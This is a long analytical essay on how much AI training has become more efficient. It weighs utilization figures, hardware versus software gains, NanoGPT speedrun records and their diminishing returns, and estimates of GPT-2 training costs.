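Automated search could also make smaller gains worth pursuing. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on training. If an engineer takes a week to try an idea, at a cost of $10,000, and one idea in 20 works, each success costs $200,000 on average. An idea is then worth trying only if it would cut the training bill by at least 0.2%. If an agent's attempt costs $100 and one in 100 works, each success costs $10,000, and the minimum falls to 0.01%.

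How much this adds depends on how many gains lie below the old threshold and how large they are. A thousand gains of 0.1% would compound to a factor of 2.7, but a thousand gains of 0.01% would compound to only 1.1. Small gains in the loss also take many runs to confirm, whereas a kernel's running time varies much less and can be remeasured almost instantly. Using agents to search for small gains therefore suits kernels best, where the total gain can't exceed the headroom however many improvements they find.

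Agents already do some of this work. Amodei told Patel that some Anthropic engineers who used to write GPU kernels now have Claude write them. He estimated that coding models sped up the company's work overall by perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the speedup to snowball. Patel asked why the company with the best coding model hadn't pulled ahead of its rivals. Amodei answered that a 5% advantage had been too small to notice and that rivals also used Anthropic's models. His estimates are impressions, and he didn't say how much of the speedup came from faster training code.

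### New chips and architectures

The strongest reply to Byrnes is that companies keep moving to setups, such as Nvidia's GB200, that have new inefficiencies to remove. *LatentMoE* (2026) lists a peak of 10,000 trillion FLOPs per second in 4-bit arithmetic and a memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second for each GB200 processor. The 16-bit peak is about 2,500 trillion FLOPs per second, a quarter of the 4-bit peak.

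A 16-bit kernel that does 295 FLOPs per byte can just reach the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second. On the GB200, memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second would limit the same kernel to 2,360 trillion FLOPs per second, 2.4 times its old speed. If engineers then stored and multiplied every number in 4 bits, the kernel would do 1,180 FLOPs per byte and its limit would rise to 9,440 trillion. The new chip therefore creates room for another factor of 4 from software, though actual gains would be smaller, as they were for 4-bit attention.

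New architectures can also lower utilization. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which saves arithmetic. Byrnes estimates that this improves training efficiency by 2 to 3 times. But the experts sit on different chips, so the chips must exchange tokens. *LatentMoE* considers a model with 128 experts spread over 64 GB200 processors, with eight experts active for each token. The links between processors carry 0.9 trillion bytes per second in each direction, about a ninth of the memory bandwidth. Engineers can raise utilization again by speeding up this exchange.

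However, restoring lost utilization is not an extra gain. Suppose the new architecture halves the FLOPs a run needs but also halves utilization from 40% to 20%. The run takes as long as before. If engineers then bring utilization back to 40%, the run takes half as long, for a total speedup of 2x. Counting the saved FLOPs and the restored utilization as separate gains would wrongly give 4x.

### Utilization from 2019 to 2026

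If engineers were doing more than keeping up with new hardware, utilization should have risen over the years. The same reader's comment on Byrnes's post also collects published utilization figures from 2019 to 2025, which range from 30% to 55% with no clear rise. The reader had an AI model draft most of the comment and then revised it heavily.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) provides data to extend the series. With Megatron Core, a software library for large training runs, DeepSeek-V3 trained at 368 trillion FLOPs per second per H100, 1,048 trillion per GB200 and 1,233 trillion per GB300. The table's percentages for these runs use 16-bit peaks of 989 trillion for the H100 and about 2,500 trillion for the two newer chips.

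| Year | Model or system | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | one V100 | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| 2024 | MegaScale | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 on Megatron Core | 1,024 H100s | 37% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 on Megatron Core | GB200s | 42% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 on Megatron Core | GB300s | 49% |
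| 2026 | Beam | B300s | 21% |

The 2019 figure is for a single chip, which doesn't have to communicate with others, so it isn't comparable with the figures for large runs. Even if it were, a rise from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024 would be growth of only about 13% a year. Among the large runs, PaLM's 46% in 2022 is higher than most of the later figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out attention's own arithmetic, but that was only about 2% of the total, so the omission doesn't explain Beam's low figure.

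The rise from 37% on the H100 to 49% on the GB300 is harder to interpret. The H100 run used 8-bit arithmetic, but the 37% is a 16-bit equivalent, and the run's utilization was about 19% of the chip's 8-bit peak. The Llama 4 figure is also a 16-bit equivalent, and a run in 8-bit arithmetic would have reached about 20% of the 8-bit peak. These lower percentages better indicate how much faster training could get, about 5 times in each case, although communication between chips will prevent a large run from gaining all of it.

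Most of the speedup from the H100 to the GB200 came from the hardware. Throughput on DeepSeek-V3 rose by a factor of 2.8, while the chips' peak 16-bit speed rose by a factor of 2.5. So higher utilization contributed a factor of only about 1.13, and faster links between the newer chips may account for some of that.

These figures support Byrnes's view that optimization mostly keeps utilization steady. But training on 32,000 chips at 39% utilization is much harder than running one chip at 30%, so steady utilization doesn't mean the work was easy.

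### Counting chip growth twice

Byrnes's charge of double counting follows from the same figures. In the GB200 example, peak throughput rises about tenfold, from 989 trillion to 10,000 trillion FLOPs per second. The engineers who convert the kernel to 4 bits could fairly record a compute multiplier of 4. But the tenfold rise already includes the gain from using 4 bits, so an analyst who multiplies it by the engineers' 4 gets 40, when the kernel is at most 9.5 times as fast as it was on the H100.

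One of Byrnes's readers points out that hardware and software progress are hard to separate. A chip's 4-bit circuits and the software written for them are useless without each other. The split of credit between them is a matter of convention, but the total speedup must be the same however it is divided.

Amodei's definition can avoid counting hardware twice, because he measures a multiplier by the cost of a result and includes better hardware among the causes. If a company doubles its spending while the cost of a result falls fourfold, it gets eight times as many results, and hardware counts once. Multiplying the fourfold figure by the growth in the company's FLOPs counts hardware twice, because both figures include the better chips.

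On that reading, hardware accounts for part of the fourfold annual rate, but not most of it. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that FLOPs per dollar increase by 30% a year. Dividing 4 by 1.3 leaves about 3.1 times a year for software and data, still far more than the 30% a year that Byrnes allows for learning algorithms.

Byrnes finds such a rate implausible over a long period. Fourfold progress each year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000, and he thinks Amodei's description implies a factor of at least 3,000. Some readers objected that Amodei was guessing at the current rate and that progress may have been slower when fewer researchers worked on the problem. Byrnes doubts it was slower, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful then. If the rate rises only because companies hire more people, the rise would be weak evidence that the gains sustain further research.

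As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600, or 2.5 per year. Byrnes suggests this might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from better data, though this split is a guess that fits the total. Without the hardware factor, the cost fell by a factor of about 1.9 per year, well short of 3.1. However, nanochat is a very small model, and some algorithmic changes save more at larger scales.

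If Byrnes's split is roughly right, better algorithms and data contributed a factor of 40, compared with 2.5 from optimizations. Peak throughput doesn't limit improvements in algorithms and data, but they are harder to test than a faster kernel, because developers have to train a model to find out whether a change works.

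## What the human speedrun records show about diminishing returns

If people find the best ideas first, each further gain should take more work than the last. Company claims about compute multipliers can't test this, because companies rarely say how much work the gains took. The NanoGPT speedrun is better evidence, because the task has stayed the same and the repository describes every record. People did almost all the work. According to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, agents share credit for only four of the first 77 records.

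### Two years of records

The times below come from *Modded-NanoGPT* up to record 41 and from METR after that.

| Period | Records set | Record time (minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2024 | 2 | 45 → 31.4 | 1.4 |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 3–21 | 31.4 → 2.93 | 10.7 |
| February to mid-July 2025 | 22–26 | 3.01 → 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Mid-July to October 2025 | 27–41 | 2.86 → 2.35 | 1.22 |
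| October 2025 to March 2026 | 42–77 | 2.35 → 1.43 | 1.64 |
| Spring 2026 | 78–82 | 1.43 → about 1.35 | 1.06 |

Progress in the speedrun picked up again in mid-2025 after a stall that could reasonably have looked like the end of the contest. Contestants had cut the time more than tenfold in four months, then set no records between 26 January and 24 May 2025. According to one contestant's account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July. By March 2026 it had halved. Progress was about 1% a month during the stall, 6% a month from mid-July to October and roughly 10% a month over the winter.

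Part of the stall came from a change in the rules. After record 21, the organisers began timing ten previously untimed steps and banned the slow compiler option. Under these rules and with a newer version of PyTorch, the same program took 3.014 minutes instead of 2.933. Contestants needed several improvements to get back to January's time, and they didn't beat it until 13 July.

Some of the leading contestants had also moved to the medium track. Between February and April 2025 they set six records there, cutting the time from 29.3 to 24.5 minutes, though the organisers let the later entries use the compiler option that the main track had banned. So the quiet months on the main track reflect where contestants were working as much as how many ideas remained.

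The 77-second time from June 2026 came from an automated system. Recursive, the company that built it, reports 77.5 seconds in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), compared with a previous best of 79.7.

### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026, METR classified all 77 records with the help of an AI coding assistant. On one scale, METR rated how non-obvious each idea was. "Shallow" ideas are changes such as upgrading a library or tuning a number, "moderate" ideas are adaptations that need expertise, "deep" ideas are novel, and "breakthrough" ideas are new research that others widely adopt. Shallow and moderate records together account for a factor of about 21 in the total speedup of 31, and deep and breakthrough records account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

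The other scale recorded where each idea came from. Ideas that contestants imported from a paper or library gave a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas they adapted with significant changes gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented for the contest gave 1.6-fold. These multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. Measured by logarithms, so that equal percentage gains count equally, imported ideas supplied 55% of the speedup and invented ones 14%.

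Record 12 is typical of the records that relied on imported work. A contestant replaced the model's dense attention over 1,024 tokens with FlexAttention, a newly released part of PyTorch that lets developers specify which tokens attend to which, and the time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Building FlexAttention took sophisticated engineering, but somebody else had done it, and METR describes the contestant's part as essentially a migration.

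Record 3 introduced Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and others developed for the contest. An ordinary optimizer takes large steps in the few directions where the gradient (the matrix of suggested changes to the parameters) is strong, and small steps elsewhere. Any matrix G can be written as U S Vᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains their strengths. Muon replaces G with U Vᵀ, so every direction gets a step of similar size. Computing U Vᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan reports that the model learns about 1.5 times as much from each token, while running time increases by less than 2%. Large models including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have since adopted Muon.

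Record 58 introduced a new form of attention in which heads work in pairs. METR found no clear precedent for it. The change made training 3.1% faster, a large gain for a record set after early 2025.

These figures depend on the order in which contestants found the improvements. Muon cut training time by a factor of only 1.26 when it was introduced, because the rest of the model was still crude. *modded nanogpt remixed*, a repository that rearranges the contest's improvements into cleaner baselines, trains a well-tuned standard transformer in 10 minutes 15 seconds with the older Adam optimizer and in 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a factor of 1.68. Some of that difference comes from later refinements to Muon. Even so, METR's figure of 1.6 for all inventions together is probably too low.

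The same baselines show that much of the early speedup came from contestants applying other people's research. A standard architecture with good settings and no new optimizer cuts the time from 45 minutes to about 10, a factor of 4.4. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of later records.

If Muon supplied 1.26 of the factor of 1.6, the other 19 or so inventions together supplied about 1.27, or roughly 1.3% each. That is also the average for all records since January 2025, so inventions have not been small by the standards of the later contest. As contestants ran short of existing techniques to copy, they started inventing and kept improving the record at the new, slower rate.

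### Two curves through the same records

There are two quite different ways to read the later records. A commenter on an online forum plotted the logarithm of the record time against the logarithm of the record number and fitted straight lines. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

t(n) = a × n^(−s)

where t is the time of the nth record, a is a constant and s is the steepness of the line. A test that tries every possible breakpoint put the main break at record 12, the switch to FlexAttention. The slope was −0.80 before the break and −0.53 after it. According to the commenter's summary, which an AI model wrote, the easy early ideas gave way to smaller refinements, and progress then followed the shallower line quite closely.

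A power law implies diminishing returns, since the gain from one more record is approximately s / n. With s = 0.53, that gain is 2.8% at record 19 and 0.65% at record 82.

METR reached a different conclusion in July 2026. It found that the average gain per record, measured over any sizeable stretch, has been stable since record 19 in January 2025. Training time fell by 57% over the 63 records in that period, a compounded average of about 1.3% per record, and no single record contributed more than 8%.

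Over the whole stretch the two readings are almost impossible to tell apart. A slope of −0.53 predicts that the time should fall by 54% between records 19 and 82, and the actual fall was 57%. But splitting the stretch at record 41 separates them:

| Records | Cut predicted by slope of −0.53 | Cut predicted by 1.3% per record | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 82 | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| 19 to 41 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
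| 41 to 82 | 31% | 42% | 42% |

The constant rate has to match the first row, since the 1.3% comes from that total, but it did not have to match the other two. The power law predicts too much progress in the first part and too little in the second. Allowing for the change in timing rules raises the first part's gain to about 1.4% per record, but the power law's predictions are still far from the recorded gains. The list therefore shows almost no decline in the percentage gained per record since January 2025.

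Returns did fall very sharply before that. The first 19 records averaged a cut of about 14% each, ten times the later figure. The commenter is right that returns fell, but they seem to have fallen once, when contestants finished catching up with known practice, and then stayed level.

Progress looks slower when measured in seconds than in percentages, because the same percentage gain saves less time as the record falls. A 1.3% gain saved 2.5 seconds at record 19 and saves about 1 second now. METR remarks that big multi-second wins have become harder to find, which is true even if contestants find percentage gains as easily as before.

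Halving the time again, to about 40 seconds, would take around 53 more records on the curve where each record cuts the time by 1.3%, but around 220 on the power-law curve.

The latest records don't show whether the constant rate or the power law fits better. From record 78, at 85.56 seconds, to record 82, at about 81, the average gain was again 1.3%, but four records are too few to mean much, and one entry that spring gained only 0.7%, close to the power law's figure. The best time then fell about another 1.8%, to 79.7 seconds. That could be one or two records at the constant rate or about three under the power law, so which curve it supports depends on how many records it took. Recursive's entry then cut the time by 2.8% in one step, more than either curve predicts, but it combines the results of a large automated search, so it can't show whether people are finding new ideas harder to come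 by.

### How much work a record takes

Even if the gain per record held steady, returns would be diminishing if each record took more work than the last. Contestants whose ideas yield smaller gains can combine several into one entry, and they have some reason to, because very small gains are expensive to confirm. Some small gains are still entered, such as record 28, which improved the time by only 0.2%. But judging whether returns are diminishing requires a measure of effort, and the number of records is a poor one.

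METR tried to estimate it by interviewing two contestants who together had set about 30% of the records, and asking them how long six of their records took. For each one, the hours per 1% follow from their answers:

| Record | Change | Speedup | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Mixing each token's representation with the previous one | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | A more accurate calculation inside Muon, from a paper | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
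| 43 | A one-line change, from a paper | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | A schedule for the batch size | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | A reformulated older idea with a three-phase schedule | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | Attention heads in pairs | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

Together, the six records took 142 hours and gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Individual records ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1%, so a different choice of six could easily have changed the average.

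To cover the rest, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each record's code changes, discussion and timing logs and estimate how many hours one experienced engineer would have needed. The average was 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1%. On the six records that also had contestants' estimates, the model's estimates came to 37% less, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. Because this factor is based on only six records, it could plausibly be anything from 1.07 to 2.62. The adjusted average is about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

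Each 1% cut is a percentage of the remaining time, so about 84 successive cuts reduce the time by 57%. At 16 hours each, they would have taken about 1,340 hours. METR estimates the total for the whole contest at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. Before record 19, each 1% cost only about $200.

Most of that increase in hours per 1% speedup probably reflects who did the research. The estimate leaves out the hours that inventors spent on ideas that contestants later imported. METR grouped the records by origin and found that an imported change took about 2 hours per 1% and an invented one about eight times as long. The early speedup took contestants relatively little time because universities, companies and open-source developers had already done the research.

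The repository lists only what worked, so it also leaves out the large amount of time spent on failed attempts. Both contestants told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. The one who invented paired attention heads spent about three days over Christmas trying some 30 ideas, and about 20 of the 25 hours spent on record 34 went into mostly unsuccessful exploration. A student team that brought the record down to 81.2 seconds in the spring of 2026 first tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which made training slower or missed the target loss.

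The interview estimates include failed attempts on the way to a particular record, but not work that can't be assigned to one. One of the two contestants estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than he and the other contestant usually reported for a record. The estimates also leave out contestants who tried but never set a record. METR is somewhat reassured that ten people account for 90% of the total speedup, which makes a large number of uncounted contestants less likely.

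Omissions like these mean that each 1% improvement took more labor than recorded, but they don't necessarily change the trend. If contestants have always spent half their time on unrecorded thinking, the true labor per 1% is double METR's figure and still flat. The omissions would matter more if the share of failed attempts had risen over the two years, but there is little evidence on whether it did. The interviews cover only six records, all between numbers 34 and 58, so they can't show a trend from 19 to 82. The language model's estimates show no trend, even though it was instructed to treat later records as harder to work on. But the model was given only the finished code and discussion. For record 46, a small patch, it estimated about 7 hours, while the contestant reported 40 hours of reading and experiments. If contestants now try 40 ideas for each success instead of 20, the finished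 patch could look the same, and the model's estimates could miss the increase.

The contestants thought the time needed to set a record had not fallen with experience. Their tools and intuition had improved, but the remaining ideas had become harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled. This supports the finding that the effort per record stayed flat, and also suggests why that might not last. An experienced contestant with a good testing setup in 2026 needed about as much effort to find an idea as a less experienced one did in 2025, so the ideas had probably become harder to find. AI assistance may have hidden some of the increase in difficulty too, since the student team used language models to look for ideas.

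The interviews give some reason to doubt that freed compute will lead to further progress. The two contestants each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records, and mostly tested on a single chip. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them told METR. Faster training made their experiments cheaper, but by their own account it did not ease that bottleneck. A company training models thousands of times larger may well be in a different position, since its experiments are expensive.

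### Noise and fixed costs in a very short race

As runs get shorter, timing becomes a problem. Two machines with the same type of chip run the same program at slightly different speeds, so a contestant who wants to claim a record reruns the old program, runs the new one on the same machine, and reports the difference. The maintainer subtracts this difference from the official record. In one example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, and the contestant's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the old program and 86.22 to run the new one. The difference was 0.52 seconds, so the new record became 85.58 seconds.

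The machine's 0.64-second offset was larger than the 0.52-second improvement. Taking differences removes most of that offset, but every official time now depends on a long series of small measured differences, each with some error. The errors may also be biased in one direction, because contestants are more likely to submit a change when luck has made it look good. Setting a record doesn't require rerunning records 19 and 82 side by side, but doing so would be a simple check on the 57%.

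Overhead that doesn't shrink with training time has the opposite effect. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach points to kernel warm-up and data loading, which may take up a larger share of the total as runs get shorter. Suppose loading and other fixed work take 4 seconds. That is 0.15% of a 45-minute run but 5% of an 81-second one, so making everything else 1% faster now improves the record by only 0.95%. The effect is still small, and contestants can reduce the fixed time too. Part of the gain in record 33 came from fetching data in the background while the chips were busy. In a 20-second run, the same 4 seconds would be a fifth of the total, and record times could level off even if models were still learning more from each step.

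Gains in this contest may not carry over to other models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version of the program, which was then about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the performance of the largest GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. Much of the benefit, but not all, survived the twelvefold increase in size, and that version was early. Jordan concedes in *Modded-NanoGPT* that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work at scale. If later records depend more on fitting the recipe to this one small model, the rate of useful discoveries could be falling even while the gain per record stays at 1.3%.

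### The price of the next doubling

Economists have a standard way to describe how research gets harder. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995,

Ȧ / A = R × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, here the speed of training, and Ȧ / A is its growth rate. R is the amount of research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If β is one, each 1% improvement takes twice as much effort once A has doubled.

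The work needed for a 1% improvement is proportional to A^β. METR found that this work hardly changed as the speed doubled between roughly 3 minutes and 1.5 minutes, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. The power law, with its slope of −0.53, instead gives a β of 1/0.53, or about 1.9, if every record takes the same amount of work. The work needed for a 1% improvement should then have risen about fourfold between records 19 and 82. The steady gains in the record list make so large a rise hard to believe, unless the work behind each record quadrupled and neither contestant noticed.

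A smaller rise in the hours needed for each gain is quite possible. If those hours had risen by 40% while the speed doubled, β would be about 0.5, and estimates based on six recollections and a language model's reading of code could easily miss a rise of that size. A single doubling of speed is also a small range over which to measure an exponent.

METR calls the stability surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. Its figures for the early contest give some reason for the doubt. Between the first stretch and the second, the typical time fell from about 12 minutes to about 2, a nearly sixfold increase in speed, while the price of a 1% gain rose from $200 to $2,500. Taken at face value, that implies a β of about 1.4, which is too high as an estimate of how research gets harder because the early price leaves out the work of the people whose ideas contestants imported. But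 a price that looks flat for one doubling can jump when a cheap source of ideas runs out, and contestants can't know in advance when that will happen.

Gundlach also expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, as other speedruns have, but he thinks it entirely possible that training could become several orders of magnitude more efficient first, especially if contestants could make larger changes to the architecture. He estimates that nearly all of the speedup so far came from doing fewer FLOPs rather than performing them faster.

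## How much of the progress is bounded by hardware

A chip's peak throughput limits non-FLOP gains, but it doesn't limit reductions in C, the number of FLOPs a run needs. The importance of Byrnes's ceiling therefore grows with the share of training progress that has come from non-FLOP gains.

### FLOP counts for the speedrun records

The record list gives the time of each run but not its FLOPs. For *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach had two AI systems, Claude and Codex, estimate how many tokens and FLOPs each record-setting run used. For two runs on the same chips, the formula for training time splits the speedup into two factors:

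T₁ / T₂ = (C₁ / C₂) × (u₂P₂ / u₁P₁)

The total speedup is the product of the FLOP gain and the non-FLOP gain. Gundlach finds that the non-FLOP gain was only about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026. Since the total speedup was about 30×, the FLOP gain was about 27×. On a logarithmic scale, non-FLOP gains supplied about 3% of the progress.

The non-FLOP gain is the speedup divided by the FLOP gain, so any error in the FLOP estimates carries over to it. If the estimated FLOP gain were off by 30%, the non-FLOP gain of 1.1 could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.4.

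A rougher calculation supports the main finding without relying on an AI system's estimates. The contest's baseline trained 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, excluding attention's own arithmetic. The run took 45 minutes, during which eight H100s at their 16-bit peak could do 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so utilization was about 35%. Perfect utilization would have made the baseline only 2.9 times as fast, or 5.7 times if all the arithmetic were also done in 8 bits. By March 2026 the record was 31 times as fast as the baseline, so reductions in the FLOPs required must have contributed at least a factor of 5, and about 11 if most of the arithmetic stayed in 16 bits.

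The token counts are consistent with this. By late 2025, contestants had cut the number of training tokens by a factor of 13.7 and the training time by a factor of roughly 19 to 22. That leaves a speedup of 1.4 to 1.6 times from everything else, including any reduction in the FLOPs each token needs.

Many of the early changes clearly reduced C. A copy of the contest's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open software, lists a threefold increase in the learning rate, a new learning-rate schedule and a different way of encoding token order. None of these makes a chip do arithmetic faster. When Gundlach asked Claude to sort the records by main innovation, architecture changes accounted for the largest share of the speedup.

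Some records did come from non-FLOP gains, which seem to total more than 1.1×. The PyTorch upgrade sped up training by 1.09× and the 16-bit format for intermediate values by 1.05×, or about 1.14× together, and later records added more. If Gundlach's total is right, other changes must have lowered utilization in the meantime. This is plausible, because a new skip connection or gate in the model adds almost no FLOPs but makes the chip move more data. Engineers then have to rewrite the kernels to recover the lost speed, so the Red Queen pattern may appear even on a fixed set of chips.

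Gundlach suggests that non-FLOP gains were small because the 2024 baseline already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, so engineers had found most of the big savings of this kind before the contest began. This fits Byrnes's view that such gains run out. But training still became about 30 times as fast during the contest, and hardly any of that speedup came from gains that the hardware limits, which fits the view that progress will continue.

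The baseline ran at 35% utilization, which in theory left some headroom, but a small model makes that headroom hard to use. The smallest GPT-2 represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Multiplying a large batch of these lists by a 768 × 768 matrix takes about 384 FLOPs for each byte moved, just above the threshold of 295 that an H100 needs to reach its peak. Most of the smaller operations between the multiplications fall far below that threshold, so memory bandwidth limits them.

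The choice of chip also affects training time and utilization. According to Willison (2024), Karpathy's original program trained the same model in 90 minutes on eight A100s. Each A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second, so utilization was about 55%. Moving to H100s halved the time, but utilization fell to 35%.

On the medium track, Gundlach finds a larger gap between the fall in FLOPs and the fall in time, but he still considers FLOPs a good guide to progress there. His comparison for that track starts from a later record because the first has no information on FLOPs or tokens.

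Gundlach argues that companies spend so much on non-FLOP gains, even if the gains are small, because much of this work makes larger models possible instead of making existing ones cheaper. For a text of 131,072 tokens, for example, a single attention head has a table of 17 billion scores. At two bytes each, the scores take up 34 gigabytes, so two heads would fill most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. FlashAttention never stores the full table. A speedrun that uses short texts and a fixed small model doesn't measure this benefit. Byrnes puts techniques that allow longer texts in a separate category. He thinks they are probably very important but doesn't know how to express their value as a multiplier.

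### What made GPT-2 cheaper to train

The contest can't show how much non-FLOP gains contributed before 2024. For that period, several people have compared recent training runs with OpenAI's original run for the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's account of a 600-fold fall in cost, from $43,000 for GPT-2 to $73 for nanochat. GPT-2 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors, at $8 an hour each, and nanochat took 3.04 hours on eight H100s.

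Some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper rental, as the price per processor-hour dropped from $8 to $3, a factor of 2.7. Training GPT-2 took 5,376 processor-hours and nanochat took 24.3, a factor of 221. That reduction reflects faster chips as well as better software, because each H100 can do several times as much arithmetic per hour as a TPU v3. Nanochat's documentation on Mintlify ranks entries by wall-clock time, which fell only 55-fold from GPT-2 because OpenAI used four times as many processors.

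Byrnes splits the 600 into factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizations and 8 for data. The hardware factor is Epoch AI's 30% a year, compounded over seven years. He gives data a large share because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational pages. Better pages should help especially on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The split is a guess, so it isn't independent evidence for the 2.5 he gives optimizations.

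Gundlach instead estimates the non-FLOP gain from costs, comparing the original GPT-2 with a replication that Karpathy trained in 2024 for $672. He divides an original cost of up to $50,000 by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for the fall in FLOPs, which gives about $1,670. That is 2.5 times the replication's actual cost. Starting from $43,000 gives a factor of 2.1, and he settles on roughly 2.25.

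Gundlach warns that this number is very uncertain because OpenAI never reported how many passes over the training text it used for GPT-2. He assumes 10, but Epoch AI estimates a mean of about 20. With 20 passes, the FLOPs would have fallen sixfold and the non-FLOP gain would almost disappear.

The hardware factor also depends on which peak speed Gundlach uses for the H100. He takes 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second, the chip's 8-bit peak, which is twice its 16-bit peak. If the 2024 run used 16-bit arithmetic, hardware became only about 5.5 times cheaper per FLOP, close to Byrnes's figure of 6, and the non-FLOP gain rises to between 3.9 and 4.5.

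A gain of about 4× is consistent with the utilization figures. With 10 readings, the original run used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 11% of what its 32 processors could have done in a week. A fourfold rise would bring utilization to about 44%, within the usual range for large runs since 2022, and another fourfold rise would take it past 100%.

The highest estimate, which METR attributes to the researcher Parker Whitfill, is a 707-fold wall-clock speedup on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2 training, including gains such as a 16-bit number format and FlashAttention. METR also says that he and Gundlach find similar rates of improvement in FLOP efficiency, about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41, so the remaining factor of 17 to 26 must come from other improvements.

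| Estimate | What it compares | Cheaper or faster chips | Total | Non-FLOP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | GPT-2 in 2019, nanochat in 2026 | included | 600× lower cost | no estimate |
| Byrnes | the same two models | 6× | 600× lower cost | 2.5× |
| Gundlach | GPT-2 in 2019, replication in 2024 | about 10× | 64–74× lower cost | about 2.25× |
| Whitfill | GPT-2 training in 2019 and since | excluded | 707× less time | up to 17–26× |

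Whitfill's figure is larger than Karpathy's even though it excludes gains from better hardware. One possible reason is that "fixed hardware" means running the old methods on a modern chip. Code that uses 32-bit arithmetic leaves most of an H100's speed unused, so switching to 16-bit arithmetic counts as a large software gain. Byrnes and Gundlach count the faster 16-bit circuits as hardware, because they are part of what each dollar of chip rental now buys.

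Better data may explain the difference instead. Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it cut the tokens needed for the smallest GPT-2 by about a factor of 10. His yearly rate for FLOP efficiency excludes this gain. If Whitfill's figure of 707 includes it, the unexplained factor falls from 17–26 to 1.7–2.6, and the two estimates roughly agree.

On a logarithmic scale, non-FLOP gains supplied about a fifth of the software progress in Byrnes's split and could have supplied up to half in Whitfill's estimate, compared with 3% in the speedrun. Work on kernels and number formats therefore accounts for a larger share of progress in the history of GPT-2 than in the speedrun, but there is little reason to expect it to produce the same gain again. A run at 40% utilization can gain at most another factor of 2.5 on the same chip at the same precision, even if earlier work gained a factor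 of 20.

### Which FLOP gains grow with scale

A chip's peak speed does not limit the gains that come from needing fewer FLOPs, but most of the detailed evidence for these gains comes from small models. A company would benefit only if they also worked on large ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran two sets of experiments to explain an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOPs needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In the first set, they changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They varied the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the way the model encodes word order, the normalization that keeps its internal values in range, and the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies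 to those values.

Most of these changes gave a compute multiplier below 2, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The team also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Based on the product of the separate gains, the Transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after including rough estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models, the total multiplier was below 100.

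The second set of experiments tested whether the multipliers change with scale. The team trained modern Transformers, LSTMs and "retro" Transformers at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The retro version undid four improvements made since 2017. For each design, they fitted a curve of the form

L = E + a × C^(−α)

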